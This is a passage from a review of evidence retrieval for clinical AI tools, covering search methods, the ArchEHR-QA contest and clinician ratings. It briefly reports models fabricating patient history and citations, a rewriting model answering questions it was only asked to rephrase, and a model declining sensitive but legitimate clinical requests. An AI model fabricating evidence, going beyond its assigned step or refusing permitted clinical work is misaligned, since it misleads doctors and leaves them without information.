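|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Best embedding model | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both, merged | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both, merged and reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Merging the two methods did little for the typical question, but for the worst one it raised the right passage from 251st, with embeddings alone, to 185th. Every method would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest, because a language model wrote each question from the passage that the search then had to find. The questions are therefore clearer than a tired doctor's would be, and each has only one right passage.

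A general-purpose language model can also do the reranking. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025) describes three methods, in which the model scores each passage separately, compares passages in pairs, or orders a whole list. *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026) notes that such models have problems with speed, cost and fit to specialised subjects. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which a cross-encoder shortens the list before a language model reorders it.

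A system can rank passages by criteria other than relevance. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer in clinical notes, ranks the research passages it consults by their GRADE rating, a standard measure of how certain a body of evidence is. This seems sensible for journal literature, where a relevant passage can come from a weak study.

### Rewriting the question

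A language model can help by rewording the question before the search starts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main methods: paraphrasing, spelling out abbreviations, adding synonyms, and writing a guess at the answer to use as the search text (HyDE). In the potassium example, adding "raised potassium" and "calcium gluconate" to the question would let BM25 find the passage that scored zero.

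VERGE takes its synonyms from the UMLS, a large US thesaurus of medical terms, so it does not have to rely on a model's memory. For each symptom it runs one search with the symptom's name, one with the terms that appear in the patient's note, and one with broader terms from the thesaurus.

Extra words can also pull in irrelevant passages. Sahoo and colleagues left broad labels such as "Iron levels in Covid-19" out of their searches because they favoured papers that repeated those words over papers that answered the question. *PICOs-RAG* (2025) reports that a model used to rewrite patients' questions in professional language sometimes went on to answer them. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) describes a method that keeps the rewriting closer to the corpus by having the model read the first ten results before it writes five new versions of the question.

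For their baseline, a plain embedding search, Ive and colleagues had a model write a likely question for each section of a guideline and indexed it with the text, so that a doctor's question could be matched to a similar one. This improved results with two embedding models and worsened them with a third.

### Choosing sections from summaries

With a small corpus, a language model can replace the first search. Zhang and colleagues gave models a list of guideline sections, each with a summary of about 250 characters, and asked which sections were most likely to answer a question. They used 222 questions, each written from a known section. Claude Sonnet 5 returned 3.9 sections on average, and these included the right one for 93.2% of questions. The top five results included it for 72.5% of questions with BM25 and 79.7% with embeddings. The choice of model matters, as GLM-4.7-Flash, a lightweight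 model, returned the right section for only 70.7% of questions.

This works for four guidelines because all the summaries fit into one prompt, but summaries of everything in PubMed would not fit. Short summaries also omit most of a section. For example, the section on severe high blood pressure has 5,405 characters and three tables, so its summary may contain nothing that matches a question about one number in a table.

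### Judging which text is relevant

Even a good search returns a lot of text that does not help. Recski and colleagues marked 53 of 100 retrieved passages as irrelevant. In the relevant passages, the useful part ranged from most of the text to a single 92-character sentence in a passage of 4,700 characters. They trained a small model to label each token as evidence or not. Their software then joins neighbouring stretches of evidence and drops tiny fragments.

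Showing a fixed number of passages suits few questions. A tool that always shows ten will include nine irrelevant passages when only one is relevant, and leave out two relevant ones when there are twelve. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a system that varies the number with the question. ArchEHR-QA is a contest in which teams answer patients' questions from excerpts of their hospital notes and identify the sentences that support each answer.

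Language models do not always give the same judgement twice, so several teams in the contest combine several judgements. Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues (2025), in *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, sampled a model's judgements several times and kept the sentences that passed a threshold. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, combined the choices of several models and compared two rules. If two models choose sentences 2 and 5 and a third chooses 2 and 9, a majority rule keeps 2 and 5, while a rule that keeps any sentence chosen at least once also keeps 9. The looser rule found more of the relevant sentences but also kept more irrelevant ones. It is probably the better rule for a tool that finds passages.

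### Drafting an answer first

It can be easier to find evidence for a specific statement than for an open question. In one method that Ive and colleagues tested, a model plays a junior doctor and answers from memory. The model then receives this draft and the guideline, with a second prompt to pick out the guideline sentences that support, add to or correct the draft. The doctor using the system sees these sentences but not the draft. This method found the most relevant text in long national guidelines.

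One example concerns when it is safe to shock the heart back to a normal rhythm in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The answer drafted from memory was within 48 hours of onset. The guideline sentences added a second condition, that nothing obvious had triggered the episode. They also included information on wider treatment that the doctor had not asked for.

Sahoo and colleagues warn that embedding search tends to favour passages that agree with a claim over those that refute it, so a mistaken draft may lead the search to text that seems to confirm it. HyDE is more exposed to this problem than the method of Ive and colleagues, because it uses the draft itself as the search text and does not prompt the model to look for corrections.

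In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the patient's note, drafts several answers, and then marks a sentence in the note as essential only if the drafts would lack support without it. This gives the model a clear test, but if every draft overlooks a fact, the sentence containing it cannot count as essential.

### Three ways to return source text

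Once the model has found the relevant text, the tool has to put it on the screen without changing it.

| Method | What the model returns | What the program does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Sentences | Shows them | Altered or invented words; wrong or missing sentences |
| Line numbers | Numbers | Prints the stored lines with those numbers | Wrong or missing lines |
| Quotation with string match | A quotation and the name of its section | Searches the section for the quotation and flags or rejects it if absent | Quotations cut so that their meaning changes; missing text |

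Copying relies entirely on the model following its instructions. Models often copy perfectly, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues, between about two-thirds and all of the quotations passed a string match, depending on the model.

A string match checks whether the quotation appears in the source, character for character. Strict matching rejects quotations with harmless differences, such as a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, so Zhang and colleagues also accepted two looser kinds of match. One ignores capitals, spacing, types of dash and the guideline's own reference marks. The other accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces appear in the section in the right order.

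A quotation that exactly matches its source can still mislead. If a guideline says "Do not give IV fluids if there are signs of fluid overload", the quotation "give IV fluids if there are signs of fluid overload" passes an exact-match check because the source contains that exact text. A program that prints whole sentences by number would include "Do not".

### The line-number method on a ten-line guideline

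The guideline below is invented and far too short for real use. The software numbers its lines and places them in a prompt like this:

```
Choose every line that helps to answer the question.
If you are unsure about a line, include it.
Reply with line numbers only, for example 2, 5-7.
```

1  ACUTE KIDNEY INJURY: FIRST 24 HOURS
2  Bloods: FBC, U&Es, bone profile, CRP, venous blood gas.
3  Dipstick the urine before inserting a catheter.
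4  Stop NSAIDs, ACE inhibitors and ARBs.
5  Reduce the dose of drugs that the kidneys clear.
6  Give IV fluids if the patient is dehydrated.
7  Do not give IV fluids if there are signs of fluid overload.
8  Request an ultrasound within 24 hours if the cause is unclear.
9  Patients with diabetes: withhold metformin.
10 Call the renal team if potassium stays above 6.5 mmol/L.

Question: Which medicines should I stop or change?
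```

Suppose the model returns "4-5". The program expands this to lines 4 and 5, checks that both exist, and prints them from the stored guideline:

> Stop NSAIDs, ACE inhibitors and ARBs.
> Reduce the dose of drugs that the kidneys clear.

NSAIDs are painkillers such as ibuprofen, and ACE inhibitors and ARBs are blood pressure drugs. Lines 4 and 5 are accurate and relevant, but the output omits line 9, which mentions metformin separately from the other medicines, after the ultrasound. Metformin is a diabetes drug that can build up when the kidneys fail and contribute to dangerously acidic blood. The correct output was "4-5, 9".

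The method guarantees that every word printed from the guideline is in the stored copy. If the model returns "14" and there is no line 14, the program prints nothing for it. Irankhah and Fodeh's program, which handles numbered sentences from patients' notes, also removes duplicates and sorts the numbers.

Printing lines faithfully does not guarantee that they come from the right document. If an earlier step had chosen a guideline on high potassium, the program would print lines from that just as faithfully. The model could also choose the wrong lines, for example by returning line 6 without line 7 when asked about fluids for a patient with fluid overload. It can also leave out relevant lines, as the omission of line 9 shows.

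If the software numbers lines as they fall on a PDF page, one sentence may have two numbers, and the model may return only half of it. Numbering whole sentences avoids this. Displaying each selected line under its heading also helps with lists such as the one under "Do not prescribe", where an item could be misread without the heading.

The instructions given to the model also affect what it returns. Ive and colleagues describe their task as finding the minimal set of lines, but in the prompt they print, they ask for the maximum number of relevant lines. A hospital that built a tool from the description alone would probably get shorter output with more omissions.

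### When nothing relevant is found

A tool should be able to return nothing, which researchers call abstention. Otherwise, a doctor who asks about a condition the corpus does not cover will see real text about something else. The first step in the method of Ive and colleagues has this weakness. The model must choose exactly one guideline from a list and is prompted to take the closest if none fits.

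A system can abstain when no passage scores above a similarity threshold, but a good threshold is hard to set. In tests by Ive and colleagues, the best-matching section had an average similarity of 0.76 with one embedding model and 0.65 with another, so a cut-off of 0.70 would suit the first model but reject much of what the second found. BM25 scores also vary with the length and vocabulary of the text. To make notes comparable, *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (AL-Smadi, 2026) divides each sentence's score by the highest score in the same note. The best sentence then always scores 1, even if it is irrelevant, so the system cannot use these scaled scores to decide when to abstain.

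The other way to handle a search that finds nothing relevant is to tell the model what to say. The NICE system's prompt tells it to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found", and Zhang and colleagues use "I couldn't find guidance on this in the loaded guidelines". The second wording is safer because it limits the claim to what the tool searched. The NICE system holds 300 of the 2,164 documents its developers downloaded, and leaves out NICE's separate appraisals of new medicines. A doctor asking about a new drug could take the first message to mean that NICE has published nothing on it.

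A tool that returns nothing too readily will also omit relevant passages. A reasonable compromise is to show the closest results with a plain warning that they may not answer the question, since the reader can still reject them.

### Links back to the source

A link lets the reader check the text around a passage. The NICE system instructs the model to include links from the retrieved text and not to invent any, but the model may not comply. Having the software build the link is safer. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the model gives a section identifier with each quotation, and the interface can then show a small numbered link to the quotation. The string match searches only the named section, so it also catches real quotations given with the wrong identifier.

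Links are most useful when they open the document at the right line. In an example from Ive and colleagues, a tool returned the criteria for sending home a patient with ureteric colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone on its way to the bladder, but the details of the stone's size and position were in a separate table. A link to that point in the guideline would give the doctor a chance to see the table. The screen should also show the guideline's title, date and hospital, because they are the quickest way to notice that it is the wrong one.

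### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so the model can search, read the results and search again. Zhang and colleagues mention DR Tulu, a research agent that writes long answers and cites short extracts to support them. A passage-finding tool could use the same loop and show only the extracts.

Searching again can find a passage that an earlier search missed. In the mock guideline, an agent that had found lines 4 and 5 might next search for "diabetes drugs in kidney injury" and find line 9. If each search missed a passage 20% of the time and the misses were independent, three searches would all miss it less than 1% of the time. In practice, different searches tend to miss the same passages. For example, no rewording of the query will find a flowchart that nobody converted to text or a guideline that is not in the corpus.

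Each extra search also takes time and adds passages that someone has to filter. The agent decides when to stop by judging whether the passages it has already found are enough. It has little reason to keep searching when a list of medicines lacks only metformin.

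## Tests against passages marked in advance

Experts can mark every relevant passage in a text before a tool searches it. A program then compares the tool's choices with the marks and calculates precision and recall. Researchers can use the same marks to score any number of systems without asking anyone to rate the results. They can also directly count the relevant passages each system missed.

A tool's score depends on how well the experts marked the passages. If they overlooked a sentence that also answers the question, a tool that returns it loses points. The test of the NICE guideline search counted only one passage as right for each question, so a second guideline that answered the question equally well earned no credit. The test also doesn't measure how well the search handles an answer spread over several guidelines.

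### How ArchEHR-QA works

Several of the systems in the previous section came from the ArchEHR-QA contest, which uses marks made by people. Sarvesh Soni and Dina Demner-Fushman of the US National Library of Medicine ran it in 2025 and 2026. Each case pairs a patient's question with an excerpt from a hospital note whose sentences are numbered. The dataset's page, *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), lists 167 cases: 20 for development, 100 for the 2025 test and 47 for the 2026 test.

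The questions and the notes come from different people. For *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) took the questions from posts on a public health forum and the notes from MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from one institution. They used BM25 to find notes that resembled each post, read the top ten and kept those that could help answer it. Where necessary, they changed details in the post, such as "mother" to "father". They also gave the teams a short version of each question, phrased as a clinician would.

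Annotators labelled every sentence in the excerpt as essential, supplementary or not relevant. In one published case, a patient with sludge in the bile duct asks why medication could not have flushed it out. Doctors had instead recommended ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct with a camera passed through the mouth. Of the excerpt's eight sentences, the essential ones are 1, 5, 6 and 7, which describe the blockage, the tube that doctors placed to drain it, the second blockage and the removal of the stones. Sentences 2 and 8 are supplementary, and 3 and 4 are not relevant.

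The organisers print a sample answer from a computer system that cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. The strict score counts only essential sentences as right, while the lenient score used in 2025 also counts supplementary ones:

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 | 0.60 |

The main measure of evidence in both years was strict micro F1, which the organisers report out of 100. "Micro" means the program pools the sentences from all cases before calculating F1, so cases with more essential sentences count for more.

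Sentence 3 in this example says that pus was draining from the duct and that the patient needed at least a week of intravenous antibiotics. The answer key labels it irrelevant. But pus in a blocked bile duct is a strong reason to drain the duct instead of relying on drugs, so another doctor could reasonably have marked it as evidence.

### Disagreement over the answer key

Disagreements about how to label a sentence were common. Licensed clinicians reviewed the first labels for 3,450 sentences and kept 77.1% of those labels. A second reviewer then kept 84.7% of the clinicians' labels. In both rounds, the most common change was to downgrade a sentence from essential to supplementary. The reviewers could see the existing labels, so people working independently would probably have agreed less often.

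These changes had a large effect on the 2025 results. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, scored the same submissions with a preliminary key and again with a key revised after the annotators had settled their differences. The team ArgHiTZ had the highest strict F1 under the first key, 60.5, but scored 50.1 under the revised key and fell to twelfth on that measure.

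The published figures show how much the key changed. The number of essential sentences equals the number a system returned, multiplied by its precision and divided by its recall. For LAMAR, the team that came first under the revised key, the calculation gives:

First key: 60.6 ÷ 53.6 = 1.13 essential sentences for each one returned

Revised key: 49.6 ÷ 72.0 = 0.69

LAMAR's submission was the same both times, so the revised key must have had about 39% fewer essential sentences. The other teams' scores give the same result. So if the organisers had entered their first key in the contest, its precision against the revised key would have been at most 61%, and its F1 at most 76 even with perfect recall.

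A score of 60 in this contest is therefore better than it sounds. A careful doctor working alone would probably fall well short of 100, though nobody tested this.

Organisers of large search competitions partly remedy incomplete marking by pooling. Judges read the top results from all the competing systems, so they can mark a relevant passage even if only one system found it. Pooling does not help when judges disagree about what counts as relevant, which was the main difficulty here.

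### The 2025 results

In 2025 each system had to write an answer of up to 75 words and cite the sentences that supported it. The organisers received 75 submissions from 29 teams and published scores for the 24 teams that described their systems. LAMAR had the best strict F1 under the revised key, at 58.8, with 49.6% precision and 72.0% recall. Half of the 24 teams scored below 50.

A system that cited every sentence would have scored about 40, since roughly a quarter of the sentences were essential. Five of the 24 teams scored lower. The organisers' baseline, a Llama model with simple instructions, scored 43.7. Of the sentences it cited, 65.3% were essential, but it cited only 32.8% of all the essential sentences.

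The 2025 contest scores depend on both finding evidence and writing an answer. A system may have found a relevant sentence but left it uncited because the answer had no room for the point. The scores therefore probably understate how much relevant text the models could have found if that had been their only task.

One experiment in the dataset paper is relevant to search. Soni and Demner-Fushman gave the Llama 4 model either the whole excerpt or only the sentences that a small embedding model had picked as most similar to the question. Llama 4 cited 47.6% of the essential sentences when it had the whole excerpt and was told to write the answer before adding citations, and 32.8% when it had only the picked sentences. The order of the steps also differed, so the filter may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits the warning that later steps can't recover a line the first search misses.

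### Choosing the minimal set in 2026

The 2026 contest had four subtasks, and one of them is close to what a passage-finding tool does. The system was given the question and the excerpt, and had to return only the numbers of the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2026 Shared Task*, report 198 runs from 43 teams across the four subtasks. The largest gains over the organisers' baseline came in the two subtasks about evidence.

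The best strict micro F1 for choosing sentences at ArchEHR-QA 2026 was 63.7. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system and gives the scores of the top six. The last row below is a plain embedding search described in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026).

| Team | Precision | Recall | Strict micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
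| Neural | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7 |
| OptiMed | 56.7% | 71.3% | 63.2 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 59.3% | 67.0% | 62.9 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 52.3% | 75.7% | 61.9 |
| TJU222 | 54.6% | 70.0% | 61.4 |
| TAMU-NLP-Lab | 56.7% | 65.9% | 60.9 |
| sebis (embedding search) | 37.9% | 80.7% | 51.6 |

For an excerpt with ten essential sentences, the winning system would on average return about eleven sentences, including seven of the essential ones, and miss the other three. Many of its wrong choices were supplementary sentences, and its precision rises to 77.8% if those don't count as mistakes. The missed essential sentences matter more for safety, and the lenient scoring doesn't change how many there are.

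The ranking would change if the contest ranked teams by recall. Yale came fourth but found the largest share of essential sentences among the top six teams. The embedding search, which ran on a laptop, found even more by returning a lot of text. If about 28% of the test sentences were essential, as in the development cases, it returned about 60% of each excerpt, which is tolerable when the excerpt is a page long. On the development cases, returning everything scored 44.1 and the embedding search scored 51.7, so most of the search's score came from returning so much text.

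Less than one point separates first and third place, and a handful of sentences could reverse the order. Majeedi and colleagues came first with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, while the Illinois and Yale teams used the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and scored slightly lower. Majeedi and colleagues had software search for the best prompt wording, ran the model five times on each case and kept the sentences that at least three runs chose. These results suggest that stronger models alone won't raise the score much while people disagree about which sentences are essential, though three teams are too few to settle the point.

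### The errors teams describe

Irankhah and Fodeh, the Yale team, found that their models disagreed mainly about borderline sentences. On the development cases, keeping every sentence that at least one model chose gave an F1 of 64.2, against 53.4 for majority voting. Majority voting gained 8 points of precision but lost 21 points of recall. They conclude that missing evidence appears more harmful than including extra sentences, but their figures don't measure harm.

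The paper presents its final step as a conservative filter for doubtful sentences, but that step raised recall from 63.6% to 81.0%. Removing sentences cannot raise recall, so the step must also have added some.

The Illinois team's recall fell from 81.8% on the development cases to 67.0% on the test. Arvan and colleagues suggest that the 47 test cases differed from the 20 development cases, and the test excerpts were longer, averaging 34 sentences instead of 21. The set-ups also differed, because the first figure comes from the best single run and the second required four of seven runs to agree. Majority voting lowered recall sharply for the Yale team and may have done the same here. Whatever the cause, a hospital that tuned a tool on 20 cases and relied on that result would have expected it to miss fewer than one in five essential sentences, when it would actually have missed about one in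 three.

Some failures were unrelated to judging relevance. The Illinois system calls its models through a commercial service, and in 11 cases the service's content filter silently returned nothing. Retrying usually worked. In 8 cases the model itself declined to respond, always on sensitive clinical content. A doctor searching a record for evidence of an overdose or an assault might see an empty screen and conclude that the record contains none, unless the software reports the refusal as an error.

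The systems did much better at a related subtask, in which the organisers supplied the clinician's finished answer and each system had to match the answer's sentences to the sentences in the note that support them. The best F1 was 81.5. Neural, Illinois and Yale scored between 78.6 and 80.4, 15 to 19 points higher than when they had only the question. The comparison isn't exact, because the matching subtask used 147 cases, including the 100 from 2025. But it suggests that models are fairly good at recognising support for a given statement, and that much of the difficulty is working out what a full answer must include. This also helps to explain why drafting an answer before searching can work.

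The answer key for this subtask contains mistakes. In a published case about a woman who received antibiotics after a head injury, sentence 5 of the note reports that an X-ray showed pneumonia. The clinician's reference answer cites sentence 6 for that finding, but sentence 6 mentions only that doctors started antibiotics for the pneumonia.

### Excerpts are much shorter than records

The excerpts in the first 134 cases averaged 381 words, and the longest had 1,028. The 2026 test excerpts averaged 497 words. A single hospital stay can produce far more text, and a patient's whole record may cover decades. The ArchEHR-QA task page describes the contest as a step towards answering questions from the whole record.

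The organisers also made the excerpts easier to search by deleting paragraphs with no relevant sentences, except some that gave useful context, such as headings. A person had therefore already narrowed each note to the part that contained the answer.

By a rough calculation, in an excerpt of 34 sentences with ten essential ones, the winning system would wrongly pick about 4.5 of the other 24, or nearly one in five. If the same ten essential sentences were in a record of 340 sentences and the system made mistakes at the same rate, it would return about 61 wrong sentences along with 7 right ones, and its precision would drop from 60% to about 10%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because the sentences in the deleted paragraphs were further from the subject and easier to reject, but the contest results can't be used to work out how much smaller.

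The cases also barely test whether a system returns nothing when the notes contain no evidence. The organisers kept only notes that could help with the question, so a system that always returns something is rarely wrong. In a real record the answer is often missing, for example when nobody wrote down whether a patient has ever reacted to penicillin.

The test questions also differ from those doctors ask during a shift. Most of the published examples come from patients or relatives who want to know why something happened, such as why surgeons operated or why a doctor recommended a heart test. Answering them means gathering several sentences that together explain a decision. The answer to a clinician's question about the last potassium result is on a single line, which a tool might find far more reliably than it finds the passages in these tests.

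### Whether the scores track the quality of answers

A high overlap with the marked sentences doesn't guarantee a good answer. After the 2025 contest, Soni and Demner-Fushman had medical students rate 2,800 answers from 28 systems, three students per answer (*Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, 2025). The students judged, among other things, whether each answer used the evidence in the note. The researchers then compared the students' ranking of the systems with the ranking by citation scores.

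Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau between the ranking by citation F1 and the ranking by the students' ratings was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on how the ratings were combined. The two rankings therefore agreed on roughly two pairs in three, compared with one in two by chance. Tau was similar for recall, at 0.32 to 0.39, but only 0.11 to 0.16 for precision. The students often disagreed with each other about the use of evidence, so some of the mismatch comes from their ratings and not from the citation scores.

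Another explanation, from Soni and Demner-Fushman, is that most systems choose their citations in a separate step before they write. The citation score then mostly measures that choice, not whether the text uses the citations properly. In an example from their dataset paper, Llama 4 was asked about a patient's antibiotics and correctly answered that she had developed pneumonia, but it attributed the decision to "a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels". An X-ray doesn't measure oxygen, and the note didn't support the claim. In other answers the model cited a relevant sentence but misreported it, an error that a tool printing the sentence itself would have avoided.

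## Clinicians' ratings of what models retrieve

Nobody can mark every relevant passage in a large collection, so researchers usually test search on one by asking clinicians to rate what the system returned. This makes it easy to overlook relevant passages that the system missed.

Clinicians' worries show the same bias towards what is on the screen. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing interview study in which all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised fabrication as a concern. None had thought seriously about missed information until the interviewer brought it up, and then all eight agreed it was a significant problem.

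### Searching hospital notes for a suspected diagnosis

An early study of this kind, from 2023, used models that are now several generations old. Ahsan and colleagues imagined a radiologist who sees something on an emergency patient's brain scan, suspects a condition and wants to know whether the patient's notes support it. Privacy law and hospital policy prevented the researchers from sending notes to a commercial service, so they used Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, two small open models that could run on the hospital's own computers.

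The program gave the model one note at a time and asked whether the patient was at risk of the condition, yes or no. It asked why only if the model answered yes. It used a second pair of prompts to ask whether the patient already had the condition and, if so, which signs of it the note contained.

Asking for the verdict and the explanation in a single prompt worked badly. On 40 notes paired with conditions the patients did not have, Flan-T5 correctly answered no for only 7.5% and Mistral for 27.9%, whereas asking for them in two steps led both models to answer no for all 40. With the single prompt, Mistral suggested that a patient's Tylenol, cool bath, ice packs and fan might raise the risk of pneumocephalus (air inside the skull). Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help, and one model then wrote that a feeding tube might come out of the patient's body "and into the brain". Ahsan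 and colleagues suspect that the examples pushed the model towards supporting whatever diagnosis it was given.

The baseline used for comparison was purely extractive. GPT-3.5 listed the risk factors for the condition without seeing any patient data. ClinicalBERT, a much smaller model for clinical text, turned the list into an embedding, and the baseline returned the 20 most similar sentences from the patient's notes.

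Three radiologists with 8 to 25 years of experience rated the results for 16 patient-diagnosis pairs. Eight pairs came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and eight from the MIMIC-III database. The radiologists first checked whether each item was in the note and then rated how useful it was.

| System | Useful, MIMIC-III | Useful, Brigham | Fabricated, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | 4.9% |
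| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% |
| Extractive baseline | 34.4% | 39.7% | None |

### The baseline could not fabricate but was useful less often

The baseline's design ruled out fabrication, but only about 40 of every 100 sentences it returned were useful. The other 60 were irrelevant or only weakly related to the diagnosis, and the radiologist would have to read and discard them. Of every 100 items that Mistral produced from the Brigham notes, 59 were useful, about 5 were invented, and the other 36 were real but less useful.

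The value of that trade-off depends on how many of the five fabrications a radiologist would catch, and some were very plausible. For one patient, Mistral's output included a history of chemoradiation necrosis (brain tissue damage from cancer treatment) that was not in the record. A previous episode would have been strong evidence, because chemoradiation necrosis was the diagnosis under investigation.

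The percentages also make the models look better in one respect, because the baseline always returned 20 sentences and the models usually returned fewer items. On the MIMIC-III cases, 21 of Mistral's 44 items were useful, compared with about 55 of the baseline's 160 sentences, if the radiologists rated all of them. On the Brigham cases, about 54 of Mistral's items and about 64 of the baseline's sentences were useful. The difference in distinct facts was probably smaller, since clinicians often copy text from one note to the next and Mistral could combine several reasons in one item.

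A test of recall in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. Radiologists looked at the diagnoses that 20 patients received over the following year and flagged 200 earlier notes that contained evidence for those diagnoses. Recall was 80.4% for the baseline, 70.0% for Flan-T5 and 58.2% for Mistral. Mistral, the system the radiologists found most useful, missed more than two in five of the flagged notes. The two-step prompt probably contributed, because a "no" at the first step ends the search of that note. This stops the model from inventing reasons, but it also discards real evidence when that answer is wrong.

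Ahsan and colleagues suggest filtering out fabrications using the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words it produced. A randomly chosen real item had higher confidence than a randomly chosen invented one more than 90% of the time, so a hospital could withhold items below a threshold. However, the finding rests on probably only about two dozen fabrications, and any threshold would also hide some of the real evidence found by models whose recall was already poor.

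The study has other weaknesses. The raters belonged to the research team, and their agreement was checked on only ten items from one patient. They agreed fairly well on those, with a kappa of 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers tried to keep the raters from knowing which system produced each item, but a fragment of a note looks nothing like a sentence written by a model. The researchers also excluded diagnoses with more than 20 pieces of evidence, where sorting useful text from useless text takes longest.

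To enlarge the test to 150 cases, the researchers had Mistral rate the items. It rated 55.0% of its own items useful on MIMIC-III and 59.8% on the Brigham notes, compared with 29.7% and 28.7% of the baseline's. These ratings add little to the radiologists' because Mistral was rating its own output, and it agreed with the radiologists much less about the baseline's extracts than about model-written text.

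### Searching the medical literature

To measure recall, Kim and colleagues listed the essential facts for each question before rating anything. For the top 16 passages, precision was 21.8%, the miss rate was 31% and coverage was 40.7%.

Eighteen people made 80,482 judgements for the study. Nine medical students made 30,784 of these by comparing every passage with every essential fact for its question (16 passages × 1,924 facts), and another 26,032 by matching the models' citations to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the models' answers were true and complete.

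The averages conceal a large difference between the two kinds of question:

| Measure, top 16 passages | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% |
| Essential facts covered | 53.6% | 27.8% |

Exam-style questions typically describe a patient without giving the diagnosis. The search program looks for text that resembles the question, so it may miss needed facts about a disease the question never names. Patients' questions caused other problems. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one of the models used them in its answer.

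The definition of relevance was strict in one respect, because a passage with sound background information but no essential fact scored zero. GPT-4o chose the essential facts for the exam-style questions from written explanations of the answers. A medical student repeated the task for seven questions and agreed with GPT-4o on 80.9% of the statements. A different list of essential facts would have changed the percentages, but probably not enough to make 21.8% a good result.

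### Citing the wrong passages

GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then wrote answers from the 16 passages and cited their sources. Choosing what to cite is similar to what a passage-finding tool does, which is to pick the useful text from a longer list of results.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
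| Essential facts covered by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |

Both models had about twice the 21.8% precision expected from choosing passages at random. Still, most of the passages they cited were irrelevant, and they left out more than half of the relevant ones. A clinician who read only the passages GPT-4o cited would have found fewer than a third of the essential facts.

Some references matched none of the retrieved passages, so the models had supplied them from memory. These made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a subset of these and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of those from GPT-4o and 77.2% of those from Llama. If the subset was typical, about 1.5% of GPT-4o's references overall and 27% of Llama's were untraceable.

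Retrieval did not improve the answers either. The share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68.0% without the passages to 62.0% with them, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share that covered every essential fact fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 points for Llama. Each rater judged all four answers to a question without knowing which system had written them. Raters agreed only moderately about what counted as factual, so differences of a point or two mean little.

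Irrelevant citations were part of the problem. GPT-4o told one user that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had measured how the body handles a 400 mg dose, not whether that dose was safe. A doctor who saw the study's own words would have been more likely to notice the mismatch.

The same data also contain evidence in favour of writing answers. In the earlier worked example of expected harm, an answer-writing tool could do less harm than a passage-finding tool if it filled half of the search's gaps from memory. In this study, counting partly covered facts as half, GPT-4o's answers covered 56.4% of the essential facts that the search missed, and Llama's covered 39.4%. A passage-finding tool would have shown none of them. It is therefore realistic to assume that a capable model can fill half of the gaps on general medical questions.

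Poor search results made the models use less of what they had learned in training. Without passages, GPT-4o covered 58.1% of those facts and Llama 46.7%. Apparently the models sometimes left out a correct point because the retrieved passages did not mention it.

### What rewriting and filtering repaired

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the search in two ways. To improve coverage, they had the model answer the question from memory and used that answer as the search text, much as HyDE does. To remove irrelevant text, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 3,200 passages that the medical students had judged and used it to filter the top 256 results. They tested the combination on published cases from *JAMA*'s Clinical Challenge series, and medical experts rated the passages for 27 of them:

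| Measure, top 8 passages | Plain search | Rewriting and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| Essential facts covered | 33.6% | 41.1% |
| Cases with no relevant passage | 5 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 49.0% | 63.7% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 56.7% | 62.1% |

Plain search had higher precision here than in the first experiment, but the two experiments used different cases, embedding models and numbers of passages. The repairs made the results more precise, but nearly six in ten essential facts were still missing.

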